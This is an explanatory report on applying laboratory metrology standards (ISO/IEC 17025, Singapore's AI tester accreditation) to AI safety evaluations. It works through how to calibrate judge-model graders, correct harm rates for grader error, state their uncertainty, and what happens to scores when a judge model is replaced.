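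Results should be traceable to the SI where that is technically possible. Where it isn't, the laboratory may use another suitable reference, such as the certified value of a reference material from a competent producer. It may also use a reference procedure, a specified method or a consensus standard, if it is clearly described, accepted as fit for its purpose and supported by suitable comparisons. In AI testing, this exception would allow a well-documented set of labelled answers to serve as a reference, but someone would first have to get the set accepted.

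A laboratory that uses a published method must verify that it can perform the method properly. If it invents or modifies a method, it must validate the method, that is, show that it is good enough for its intended use. If the laboratory later changes a validated method, it must determine the effect of the change and, if the old validation no longer holds, validate the method again.

Testing laboratories must also evaluate measurement uncertainty. When a test method doesn't permit a rigorous calculation, the laboratory may estimate the uncertainty from theory or practical experience.

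Software that handles the laboratory's data must work as intended before staff rely on it. The laboratory must authorise, document and validate any change to that software before use, though it may treat ordinary commercial software as sufficiently validated within its designed range. An evaluator who uses a judge model over the internet would struggle to follow the rule on changes if the supplier can update the model without notice. Using a fixed model version would help for as long as the supplier offers it.

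### Proficiency testing

A laboratory can follow all these rules and still be wrong, so the standard also requires it to compare its results with those of other laboratories where this is possible and appropriate. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends the same or equivalent samples to many laboratories and scores their answers. One common score for calibration laboratories is the normalised error:

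Eₙ = (x − X) / √(U² + V²)

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value, and U and V are their respective expanded uncertainties, with a coverage factor of 2. A score between −1 and 1 is satisfactory.

Suppose the organiser circulates a 100 g weight whose reference mass is 0.5 mg above 100 g, give or take 1 mg. A laboratory reports 3 mg above, give or take 2 mg. The difference of 2.5 mg is divided by the square root of 1 + 4, or 2.24, which gives a score of 1.1, so the laboratory fails. It would have passed with a stated uncertainty of 3 mg, because the score penalises laboratories for overstating their accuracy. Laboratories still have a reason not to claim a huge uncertainty every time, because customers would then have little use for their results.

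### No sign of a revision

The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025 is still in force. ISO confirmed it on 18 August 2023, and a standards shop listed it as current in March 2026. There is little sign that a revision has begun. ILAC's *Secretariat Update* (2025) lists the ISO conformity assessment working groups that ILAC took part in, which were revising two related standards but not this one. However, ILAC's *AIC Update* mentions revisions to its related guidance on traceability and decision rules.

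ISO/IEC 17024, a related standard, covers bodies that certify people, such as welders. According to European Accreditation, its latest revision adds a definition and requirements for using AI in certification. ISO/IEC 17025 has no equivalent rules for a laboratory that uses a model to mark its tests, so assessors would have to apply the standard's general requirements.

### Tests that end in a verdict

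Many accredited tests already produce a pass or fail verdict, and ISO/IEC 17025 requires these to have a decision rule that says how the laboratory took uncertainty into account. Suppose a gold bar must weigh at least 100 g and the balance has an uncertainty of 2 mg. A bar measured at 100.001 g passes if the rule compares the reading directly with the limit, but fails if the rule requires a 2 mg margin, known as a guard band. The margin protects the buyer but causes some good bars to be rejected.

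Decision rules are harder to write for security testing because the result may not be a number that a margin can be applied to. *A Digitalized Quality-Management Framework and Automation-Ready Compliance Architecture for Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories* (2026) is a case study of TELIGENCIA Labs, an ISO/IEC 17025-accredited laboratory in Tunisia. Its staff test connected devices and record pass, fail or inconclusive for each requirement. A decision rule then has to state what evidence is sufficient, how to treat exceptions, and who bears the risk of a wrong verdict.

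The laboratory's tools also change quickly. A new version of a network scanner might detect a weakness that the old one missed, and the same device would then fail. The case study therefore treats the versioned set of tools as something to control, much as other laboratories control their instruments. It gives exact versions for several tools, such as the network scanner Nmap 7.95-2. An earlier version of the study, Gatri, Lübeck and Kilic's *A Framework for Digitalized Quality Management in Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories* (2026), adds that the laboratory keeps a master list of its computers to document their software updates. The laboratory's procedures require more thorough validation for bigger changes to a method.

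The study's main result comes from one assessment against a European security standard for consumer devices. Of 68 test groups, 41 applied to the product. In the draft, 40 of these were inconclusive and one was a fail. After reviewers applied structured decision rules and linked each verdict to its evidence, two were inconclusive, and 37 had changed from inconclusive to pass.

This shows that the laboratory could reach a verdict, but not that its verdicts were correct. It could have eliminated every inconclusive result by passing every device. A stronger test would have included devices with known weaknesses. The study presents its figures as a description of a single case. Gatri works for both the laboratory and a university in Berlin.

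Proficiency testing was a weak point too. The laboratory's procedure used the normalised error, but its results were verdicts with no numerical uncertainty to put into the formula. Accreditation assessors also noted that it had no plan for taking part in comparisons. It had done one, comparing pass and fail verdicts with the testing company Eurofins in Germany in November 2023. Agreement between verdicts can be misleading, because two laboratories that each pass 95% of requirements at random will agree on about 90% of them.

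AI evaluation has an advantage here because a harm rate is a number, so a developer can apply a guard band to it. For 60 harmful answers among 1,000, the 95% interval from sampling alone is roughly 6%, give or take 1.5 percentage points. The developer that promised to stay under 8% would pass even with a guard band of that size, but it would fail with the new grader's 9%. A guard band gives a reliable verdict only if it also includes the uncertainty from the grader.

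### Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme

Singapore's programme grew out of a trial in which companies using generative AI worked with specialist testers. The AI Verify Foundation (2025), a subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), concluded in its report on the trial that judge models are necessary because purely human evaluation won't scale, but that they need careful design and "human calibration". Participants also suggested an accreditation framework for testing, and the government announced one on 18 May 2026. According to Singapore's Economic Development Board, EDB (2026), the foundation's reason was that businesses had trouble finding capable testers because nobody had clearly defined what a qualified one was.

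The programme has opened, and on 14 October 2026 IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named the first five accredited firms. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) lists them as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), Ng stressed that the foundation recognises each firm for specific kinds of testing, not for every type of AI system.

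The foundation sets out its criteria in *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. It checks the testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's. It also reviews the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and whether the firm's declared business matches its capabilities. Firms must commit to doing business in Singapore. They pay no fees but must renew their accreditation after 12 months.

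The foundation also warns buyers that accreditation doesn't guarantee a tested system is safe. An assessment covers a defined set of risks at the time of the evaluation, and "post-assessment changes and updates are not covered". The terms don't specify whether this means changes to the tested AI system, the tester's tools, or both. Either way, they don't require an accredited firm to have its service rechecked if it replaces its judge model partway through its accreditation.

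This programme differs from the national system, although both use the word "accreditation". The foundation runs it, not the Singapore Accreditation Council, and its published criteria don't mention ISO/IEC 17025. The council has its own AI programme, which it announced in *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). Under that programme, it accredits certifiers, who audit how companies manage their AI systems. UKAS, the British accreditation body, has a similar programme that started with seven certifiers. A company can earn a certificate from these certifiers by having good procedures for risk and responsibility, even if no accredited laboratory has tested its model.

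CREST, which accredits security companies, has added requirements for firms that use AI in penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems). These requirements cover AI as a testing tool, but for finding security holes rather than grading a model's answers.

None of these schemes is an ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for testing language models. Anyone who sees a laboratory claim to have one should check its schedule of accreditation, which lists the tests covered. An entry for software security, for instance, wouldn't cover grading a chatbot's answers.

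### The guidelines on graders

The foundation gives IMDA's voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), as an example. The *Starter Kit* warns that judge models can give different answers from one run to the next, score longer outputs higher, or misinterpret content in the same way as the system under test. IMDA considers it crucial for human experts to test a smaller sample to make sure that an automated grader is working as intended.

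That is good advice, but it describes verification. Calibration would require the experts to measure how often the grader misses harm and how often it raises a false alarm. IMDA recommends the classifier LlamaGuard-2-8B for one safety benchmark because it misses fewer unacceptable answers than the alternatives considered. That is a sensible reason to choose it, but users still need to know how it performs on their own system's answers. They may also switch to a grader that suits them better, but their new results may not be comparable with earlier ones.

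According to *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the foundation's software needs a judge model to test for leaks of sensitive data, and the foundation uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. As the foundation runs it, the test therefore depends on one supplier. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a tester who wants to repeat the test for years will have to replace the judge at some point.

IMDA advises running tests several times and calculating confidence intervals across the runs, though these intervals don't account for a grader's consistent bias. An assessor should question the guidelines' estimate that roughly 10,000 prompts are needed to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. With that many prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 63%. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts, even with a perfect grader.

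### A draft standard and the metrology institutes

Singapore has also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. It was on the agenda when the responsible ISO/IEC committee met in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). It will be a technical specification, which ISO publishes when a subject isn't yet ready for a full standard. It applies to systems that take text prompts and return text, and will include requirements for assessing their quality and safety and methods for interpreting the results. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as a newly registered project for which a working group had prepared a draft. The published summary doesn't mention graders, though the draft may well cover them.

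The metrology institutes are further from a scheme for testers. NPL wants to contribute standard datasets and methods for calculating uncertainty, and says national institutes such as France's LNE, Germany's PTB and Korea's KRISS have the independence for this kind of work. But it thinks the ongoing assessment of AI products is probably outside such institutes' remit, and it admits that most of them lack expertise in the social effects of AI, which is a serious gap if the measurand is harm. NPL's own projects have mostly been close to physical measurement, with AI that reads heart traces, mammograms or pollen samples.

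*Metrology as a cornerstone for trustworthy AI*, a post by the Dutch metrology institute VSL, argues that AI needs ongoing performance evaluation beyond one-off calibration. Laboratories already recalibrate their instruments and run intermediate checks, so ongoing evaluation is not entirely new to them.

In the United States, NIST's Metrology Center is an online catalogue of metrics and test methods for AI. Anyone can submit an entry, reviewers discuss it in public, and NIST states that inclusion isn't an endorsement. The entry for "compliance rate" defines it as the percentage of prompts that a model complies with. It doesn't specify who or what decides whether an answer complies, so two evaluators could both follow the definition and get different rates by using different graders. CAISI's list of open questions includes how to validate judge models.

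### Does any scheme require calibrated graders?

The draft specification and the NIST catalogue don't yet set requirements for testers, which leaves ISO/IEC 17025 and the Singapore programme to compare.

| Subject | ISO/IEC 17025 | Singapore's programme and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | The laboratory must identify and reduce risks to it | Not among the published criteria |
| Methods | The laboratory validates its own and modified methods | The foundation checks each claimed service against guidelines |
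| Reference | The SI or another accepted reference | Reference answers or criteria for the test questions |
| Uncertainty | Required, by estimate if necessary | Guidelines advise repeated runs and confidence intervals |
| Comparison with other testers | Required where possible and appropriate | Not among the published criteria |
| Changes to tools | The laboratory checks them before use | No recheck required before the yearly renewal |
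| Learned graders | No specific rule | Guidelines advise that experts check a sample |

Neither explicitly requires a tester to calibrate its graders. ISO/IEC 17025 comes closer, but how much it requires depends on how assessors classify a judge model. If they treat it as measuring equipment, its accuracy clearly affects the results, so the laboratory must calibrate it. If they treat it as part of the test method, the laboratory must validate the method and examine the effect of any new judge. Either way, the laboratory couldn't switch from the grader that gave 6% to the one that gave 9% without doing this work.

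The Tunisian laboratory suggests a more lenient outcome. It is accredited for tests that end in verdicts, without estimating numerical uncertainty. An AI tester might similarly present "harmful" as a qualitative verdict, show that the judge model agreed with experts on a sample, and satisfy its assessors without working out how far off its harm rate could be. To prevent this, an accreditation body would need to publish an interpretation of the standard for learned graders. There is a precedent in security evaluation, where the European Union's cybersecurity agency has published guidance on applying ISO/IEC 17025.

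## What a traceability chain for an AI evaluation result would require

Before asking an AI tester to calibrate its grader, an assessor would have to decide what to require. A full traceability chain, from the meaning of "harmful" to a claim in a safety report, needs six links. Arithmetic covers only some of them, and much of it already exists, because epidemiologists have long estimated how common a disease is from imperfect screening tests.

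| Link | What to document | Uncertainty that enters | What breaks the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the behaviour | The wording, with decisions on hard cases | Readings that the wording leaves open | A revised definition |
| Expert-labelled reference set | The items, each expert's votes, who voted and when | Wrong or disputed labels | Items leaking into training data, or new kinds of answer that the set lacks |
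| Calibration of the grader | Exact version, prompt, settings, parser and error counts | The limited number of reference items | Any change to the grader, its prompt or its parser |
| Evaluation run | Test prompts, chatbot version, settings and stored answers | Choice and wording of prompts, randomness in answers | Lost answers or unrecorded settings |
| Reported rate | The raw count, the correction and the interval | Everything above, combined | A correction that belongs to another grader |
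| Safety claim | The limit, the decision rule and the uses covered | Differences between the test and real use | A new chatbot version or a new use |

In the earlier example, the developer's grader flagged 60 of 1,000 answers (6%) as harmful, and the developer has promised to keep the rate under 8%.

### Defining harm and labelling the reference set

Suppose the developer borrows its definition of a harmful answer from *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a study of language-model safety. Under that definition, an answer is harmful if it supplies instructions, code or other usable information that materially helps with a harmful request. Partial help counts if someone could act on it, even if the answer includes a disclaimer. The intent behind the request doesn't make the answer harmful.

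These rules settle many cases in advance, but two careful readers could still disagree about whether a fact from a school textbook "materially" helps. Later links in the chain cannot remove this definitional uncertainty.

The study checked its judge model against 624 examples whose labels the researchers had settled themselves. This is a proper reference set, but labels from people who hadn't built the judge would be more independent.

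The developer in the example has outside experts label stored answers before they see any grader's verdict. The labeled set contains 200 harmful and 800 harmless answers. The developer searches for harmful answers to include because a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 45.

The traceability chain would also need to include every annotator's vote, because final labels alone don't show disagreement. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of safety judges, two annotators disagreed on 29 of 200 answers, and the final label for those answers was the one chosen by a designated annotator.

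### From 60 flags to a rate of 4.5%

The developer now runs the grader on the reference set. The grader flags 180 of the 200 harmful items, so its sensitivity is 0.90. It passes 784 of the 800 harmless items, so its specificity is 0.98 and its false-alarm rate is 0.02.

The flags in the real test are a mixture of harmful answers that the grader caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake. If θ is the true share of harmful answers, then:

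flagged share = 0.90 × θ + 0.02 × (1 − θ)

The flagged share is 0.06, so 0.06 = 0.02 + 0.88 × θ, and θ is 0.04 / 0.88, or 4.5%. In general:

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the example's numbers, this is (0.06 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1).

About 45 of the 1,000 answers are harmful. The grader flags 41 of them but also flags 19 harmless answers. Nearly a third of its flags are wrong, even though it classifies 98% of harmless answers correctly, because harmless answers far outnumber harmful ones.

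Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for disease screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for failure rates and notes that the judge must do better than random guessing. If a grader flags harmless answers as often as harmful ones, the denominator is zero and the flags contain no information about the rate.

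### How uncertain the 4.5% is

Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty. Write p for the flagged share, n for the number of test answers, q₁ for sensitivity, q₀ for specificity, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of harmful and harmless reference items:

u² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Each term inside the square brackets comes from one source of uncertainty.

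| Source | Uncertainty from this source alone | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 test answers | 0.85 points | 71% |
| Specificity, from 800 harmless items | 0.54 points | 28% |
| Sensitivity, from 200 harmful items | 0.11 points | 1% |
| All three | 1.0 point | 100% |

With a coverage factor of 2, the result is 4.5%, plus or minus 2 percentage points, so even the upper end, 6.5%, is below the promised 8%.

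Testing more answers is the cheapest improvement because it needs no new labels. With 10,000 answers and the same flagged share, the standard uncertainty would drop to 0.6 points, but testing more answers could never bring it below 0.55 with this reference set. Near that limit, money is better spent on adding harmless reference items, which matter more than harmful ones because most real answers are harmless. A rule of thumb from Lee and colleagues suggests about seven harmless items for each harmful one in this example.

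The uncertainty of 1.0 point also depends on what the rate refers to. NIST's report AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions, and the 1.0 point applies to the larger population. If the developer only wants the share of harmful answers among these 1,000, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty, and the total is about 0.8 points, assuming the grader's mistakes on different answers are independent.

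The formula leaves out some sources of uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns that standard intervals ignore how much results vary with prompt wording, model temperature and the choice of judge. More data makes this worse, because the interval narrows around a value that would change with another reasonable wording. The developer could repeat the test with reworded prompts. If the corrected rate then varied by 0.8 points beyond what chance explains, the combined uncertainty would be √(1.0² + 0.8²), or 1.3 points.

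### A new grader with an old correction

Now the supplier replaces the grader. The new version still catches 90% of harmful answers, but its specificity is only 0.95. On the same 1,000 answers, it flags about 41 harmful and 48 harmless ones, or 8.9% of the total. The result the developer reports depends on which calibration it uses.

| Grader | Calibration | Flagged | Corrected rate | Calculated uncertainty |
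|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 6.0% | 4.5% | 1.0 point |
| New | Old | 8.9% | 7.8% | 1.2 points |
| New | New | 8.9% | 4.5% | 1.4 points |

The second row is worse than an uncorrected figure in one respect, because it looks as if someone has fixed the problem. It comes with a formula and an interval, but the interval of about 5.5% to 10.1% doesn't contain the true rate.

Recalibrating brings the result back to 4.5%. In practice it would land near 4.5%, because the developer can only estimate the new grader's error rates. The uncertainty is larger than before because the new grader raises more false alarms.

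Recalibration is also much easier for a grader than for a balance. The experts' labels are already on file, so the developer only needs some computing time to run the new version on the 1,000 reference items and has little excuse for skipping it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) notes that some guidance for practitioners already recommends rerunning evaluations on the same human-labelled data when the judge changes.

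### Two assumptions

The correction assumes that the reference labels are free of errors. If the experts overlooked real harm in 8 of the 16 items that they labeled harmless but the grader flagged, the grader's specificity is 0.99 and the corrected rate becomes 5.6%. Eight wrong labels out of 1,000 would change the result by more than its stated uncertainty. The developer should therefore have new experts recheck the items on which the grader and the labels disagree, along with a random sample of the others, without knowing which are which. The random sample is needed because reviewing only the disagreements can only raise the grader's measured accuracy.

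The formula also assumes that the grader's error rates on harmful and harmless answers are the same in the real test as in the reference set. The share of harmful answers can differ, as it does here, with 20% in the reference set and 4.5% in the real test. But small differences in the error rates matter. If the real test has more medical questions than the reference set and the grader's specificity on it is 0.97, the developer will report 5.6% when the true share is still 4.5%.

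Sensitivity may be even harder to carry over. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, the judge GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of 9 harmful answers in a group of borderline cases. It caught only one of ten harmful answers that a safety judge had confidently passed as safe, and Claude Opus 5.5 caught the same one. Those ten were selected because the safety judge had missed them, so they don't measure any judge's overall sensitivity, but they suggest that different judges miss some of the same harmful answers.

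At a harm rate of 4.5%, experts would have to read about 4,400 random answers to find 200 harmful ones for the developer's reference set. If a grader picks out likely candidates to reduce the reading, the set will contain the kind of harm that graders detect, and the measured sensitivity will be too high.

Technical limits can have the same effect. One judge in *When Do Model Internals Help?* decides whether a chatbot refused by reading at most the first 1,000 characters of each response. A harm grader with that limit could do well on short reference answers but miss a dangerous step at the end of a long response.

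### Using the calibration for another chatbot

If a grader's error rates are the same across chatbots, the developer can calibrate the grader once and use it to test every model. Fiedler studied what happens when the error rates differ between chatbots.

He summarises a judge's quality by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The correction divides by J, so any error from a mismatch in the calibration is divided by J too. In the example J is 0.88, which increases that error only slightly, but a J of 0.1 would multiply it by ten.

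In one of his tests, two judges marked biology answers from two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. When error rates differ this much, a shared calibration can be seriously misleading. In one comparison, it gave a confident result that ranked the more accurate model below the other. The gap was smaller on maths questions, where the values were 0.52 and 0.40.

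Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with its interval. If the interval excludes zero, the shared calibration isn't defensible. Even if it includes zero, the calibration may still be wrong, because a small sample often fails to reveal a difference. So the developer needs some labels for each new chatbot even with a shared calibration, which reduces the saving.

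A change like this could easily be mistaken for progress. Suppose the next chatbot is as harmful as the last, but its harmful answers are subtler and the grader catches only 60% of them. The old correction then gives 3.0%, and the developer wrongly reports that harm has fallen by a third.

### Labelling a sample of the actual answers

Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, avoids the need to carry error rates over. Instead of using a standing reference set, the evaluator has experts label a random sample of the answers under test, and uses it to see how far off the grader is on average:

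rate = grader's rate on all answers + average of (expert label − grader's verdict) in the sample

A harmful answer counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0. Suppose the developer draws 200 of its 1,000 answers and the experts find 9 harmful ones. The grader flagged 8 of those 9 and 4 harmless answers, 12 in all. That is 3 more than the experts found, which is 1.5% of the sample, so the corrected rate is 6.0% − 1.5%, or 4.5% again.

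A refined version called PPI++ gives the grader a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well it follows the experts. A useless grader gets a weight near 0, and the estimate then rests on the expert labels alone. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many expert labels the combination is worth:

effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all answers))

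Here ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts' labels. The error rates in the example imply a ρ² of about 0.6, so the 200 labels give about as much precision as 380 would, and the standard uncertainty is about 1.1 points. The reference set needed 1,000 labels to reach an uncertainty of 1.0 point.

Those 200 labels cost less but apply only to this chatbot, so if it changes, the experts have to label a new set of answers. If only the grader changes, the developer can run the new version on the same answers and correct its results with the existing labels.

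The sample must also be random. If the developer used its reference set in this formula, it would find 200 harmful items and 196 flags, conclude that the grader flags slightly too few items, and report 6.4%. Lee and colleagues make the general point that methods of this kind become biased when the labelled set and the test have different shares of harmful answers, while the Rogan–Gladen correction does not.

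A standing reference set can show whether a new grader differs from the old one before anyone uses the new one, and a random sample of real answers can show whether the calibration still holds on the current chatbot. A developer that has the resources for both could check whether calibration on the reference set carries over to the current chatbot's answers, which is otherwise the hardest assumption to test.

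### Why high agreement isn't enough

Many researchers skip the correction. They show that a judge agrees well with people on a small sample and then run ordinary statistical tests on the judge's scores. Arawjo tested this practice with evalstats, a software package that applies prediction-powered inference to nine common tests, including the t-test, analysis of variance and several rank-based tests.

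He simulated groups with no real difference between them, so every significant result was a false positive. For each test he ran each of 2,046 scenarios 200 times, with judges that were biased, noisy or both. A sound test at the usual threshold should give a false positive 5% of the time. The corrected tests stayed close to 5%, but the same tests on raw judge scores often didn't.

High agreement between the judge and human raters gave little protection against false positives. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no verdicts, the risk fell as agreement rose, but a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 could still come with a false-positive rate of about 37%. Agreement mostly reflects whether the judge's ratings vary with people's from one item to the next. A judge can do that very well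 and still score one group slightly too high, and with enough items that bias will show up in a test as a difference between the groups.

Arawjo shows this with 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters scored all the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). A panel of six judge models agreed substantially with the raters (weighted kappa = 0.66), but the panel's raw scores did differ significantly between topics (p = 0.00019). The panel had scored essays about being busy too generously. After a correction based on 30 human-scored essays per topic, p was 0.31. Across 300 random choices of those essays, the corrected test gave a significant result 5% of the time.

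He draws practical rules from the simulations. A judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, and not worth using below 0.2. Evaluators should adjust a judge's prompt on separate data, because a judge tuned on the labelled sample will look better than it is. They should also label at least 30 items per condition. Thirty is too few for rare harms. With a harm rate of 4.5%, there is a 25% chance that 30 random answers contain no harmful ones.

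### When a straight line is enough

The Rogan–Gladen correction is linear. In the example, the corrected rate is 1.14 times the flagged rate minus 2.3 percentage points. Many evaluations use scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and an evaluator might hope to use a similar linear formula to convert a judge's scores into the scores humans would give.

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) provides some evidence on when that might work. Three people and two judge models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored 242 customer-service conversations with AI voice agents, about half from retail and half from telecoms. Across ten metrics, the judges' average scores correlated with the human ones at 0.91 and 0.94 in retail, but only 0.30 and 0.59 in telecoms. Singh and colleagues conclude that a linear correction is reasonable for retail and doubtful for telecoms.

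The retail figures are inflated by one of the ten metrics, the number of turns an agent needs to recover from a mistake, which has much larger values than the rest. Without it, the published averages give correlations of 0.70 and 0.76. Also, an evaluator would fit a separate line for each metric, across many conversations, and a correlation between the averages of ten metrics can't show whether any of those lines would fit.

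The safety scores are more informative. In telecoms, people scored the agents three to six times as high as the judges did on two safety metrics. Singh and colleagues trace part of this gap to cases such as a locked SIM card, in which the agent should hand the customer over to a person. The judges sometimes credited the agent for doing so and sometimes penalised it for not finishing the job. No calibration line can correct for the same behaviour getting two different scores, so the rubric has to change first.

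A calibration line also needs a stable reference. In one set of telecoms conversations, three people put the average number of recovery turns at 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. An evaluator would get a different correction depending on whose counts the judge was fitted to.

### A calibration certificate for a grader

A developer that has calibrated a grader needs to record the calibration in a form that others can check. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point, with 45 questions on five cards that cover the context, the evaluation criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the grader. The questions ask for the model's version and date of access, the full prompt, how the evaluator computes the final score, and any plans to maintain or retire the grader. The cards were written partly because papers often name a grader only as "ChatGPT", and because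 many researchers assume that a grader validated in one study will work in another.

The cards document a judge thoroughly, but none of the 45 questions asks specifically for its error rates with their uncertainties, or for the events that would end their validity. A calibration certificate needs both. For the grader in the example, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Grader | Judge model, version 4.1, accessed 1 December 2026, temperature 0 |
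| Prompt and parser | Rubric version 3, full text attached; the parser accepts only "safe" or "harmful"; the grader reads the whole answer |
| Measurand | Share of answers that are harmful under definition version 3 |
| Reference set | Version 2, with 200 harmful and 800 harmless answers; three experts per item, who saw no grader's verdicts; all votes attached |
| Readings | 180 of 200 harmful items flagged, 784 of 800 harmless items passed, no unreadable verdicts |
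| Sensitivity | 0.90, standard uncertainty 0.021 |
| Specificity | 0.98, standard uncertainty 0.005 |
| Correction | (flagged share − 0.02) / 0.88 |
| Known weakness | 12 of the 20 missed items concern self-harm |
| Covered | English answers of up to 500 words to single questions |
| Not covered | Other languages, longer answers, records of agents' actions |
| Check before each run | Rescore all 1,000 items; recalibrate if more than 5 verdicts differ |
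| Valid until | 1 June 2027, or any change to the model, prompt, settings or parser |
| Issued by | Name of the laboratory and its relationship to the developer |

With the raw readings, a reader can recalculate everything else. The chain includes the known weakness because a single sensitivity figure can hide lower sensitivity on some topics. If the next chatbot gets more questions about self-harm, 0.90 will be too high.

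The check before each run protects against a supplier who updates a model without changing its name. The limit of 5 verdicts is an example. A laboratory would set its own limit by running the same version several times and counting how many verdicts change by chance.

### From the rate to a safety claim

With the certificate and the stored answers, the developer can support the fairly narrow claim that, under version 3 of the definition, about 4.5% of this chatbot's answers to requests like those in the test are harmful, and that the rate is very probably below 8%. A reader can trace that claim back through the correction and the reference set to the experts' votes.

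The claim "the chatbot is safe" needs much more support than a rate of harmful answers. A rate treats all harmful answers alike, so 45 rude replies count the same as 45 recipes for poison. It also averages over a fixed set of requests, whereas an attacker will look for the requests that work. Guidance for evaluators tends not to cover this last link in the chain, from the measured rate to the claim about safety. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results, adversarial tests and tests of AI agents.

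### The cost of labels

Labeling is the main expense. If an expert needs three minutes for a short answer and three experts label each item, 1,000 reference items take 150 hours. Labeling longer interactions takes far more time. Singh and colleagues report 24 to 36 minutes per conversation, or 10 to 15 conversations in a working day of about six hours. At that pace, 1,000 conversations with three raters each would take 1,200 to 1,800 hours.

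A developer with money for 1,000 labels should ask whether it needs the grader. If the experts labelled the 1,000 test answers directly, the uncertainty would be about 0.7 points, compared with 1.0 for the corrected grader. In the example, the grader gives a better estimate only when the developer tests more than about 5,500 answers. Lee and colleagues found the same trade-off in real data. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judge models they examined was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, even with unlimited test answers. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough to do so on an easier benchmark.

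The 150 hours are easier to justify when the reference set is reused. A developer that tests a new chatbot every month, or whose grader changes twice a year, can spread them over many results. Several developers could share one set, which would spread the hours over even more results and make their harm rates comparable.

### Who could hold the references

Someone has to maintain a shared set. A developer could keep its own, as some blood-test manufacturers do with in-house calibration materials, but it would then control the standard used to judge whether it has kept its promises. A public body would be more independent. NIST is an obvious candidate in the United States, but it is still drafting general guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice asking for comments on a draft, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The national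 metrology institutes know how to maintain a reference over decades, but most would need outside experts to judge harm.

The holder of the set would have to keep most of it secret, because public items can end up in the training data of later graders, which would then do better on them than on real answers. The holder could publish a small practice set and keep the rest for calibrations. A developer would submit its grader and receive a certificate, much as a company sends its reference weight to a laboratory.

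The holder would also need to correct its own mistakes. Possolo and colleagues advise buyers of NIST's reference materials to register, so that NIST can notify them when a certificate changes. With a similar register for graders, the holder could tell every developer when experts had changed some labels, and each developer could then recalculate its past rates from the stored verdicts.

Reference items are hard to keep secret when the grader runs on its supplier's computers, because every calibration sends the items to the company that will train the grader's next version. The holder of the items could require a contract that forbids training on them, replace some of them each year, or calibrate only graders that it can run on its own machines. The last option is the safest, but it would exclude many of the judge models that developers now use.

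## What happens to scores when a judge model is replaced

A judge model's calibration is no longer valid once the supplier replaces the model. Several researchers have measured how much scores change by having the old and new versions score the same fixed set of texts, much as a laboratory checks a new reagent lot. Most of the evidence comes from essays and research proposals, and less of it covers the judge models that evaluators use in safety tests.

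### Newer judges aren't consistently stricter

*LLM Judges as Raters* had 12 language models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs, each with an older and a newer version from the same supplier.

| Version change | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
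| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five shifts are larger than chance would produce. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two school years, its average would fall by 133 points even if the pupils wrote equally well.

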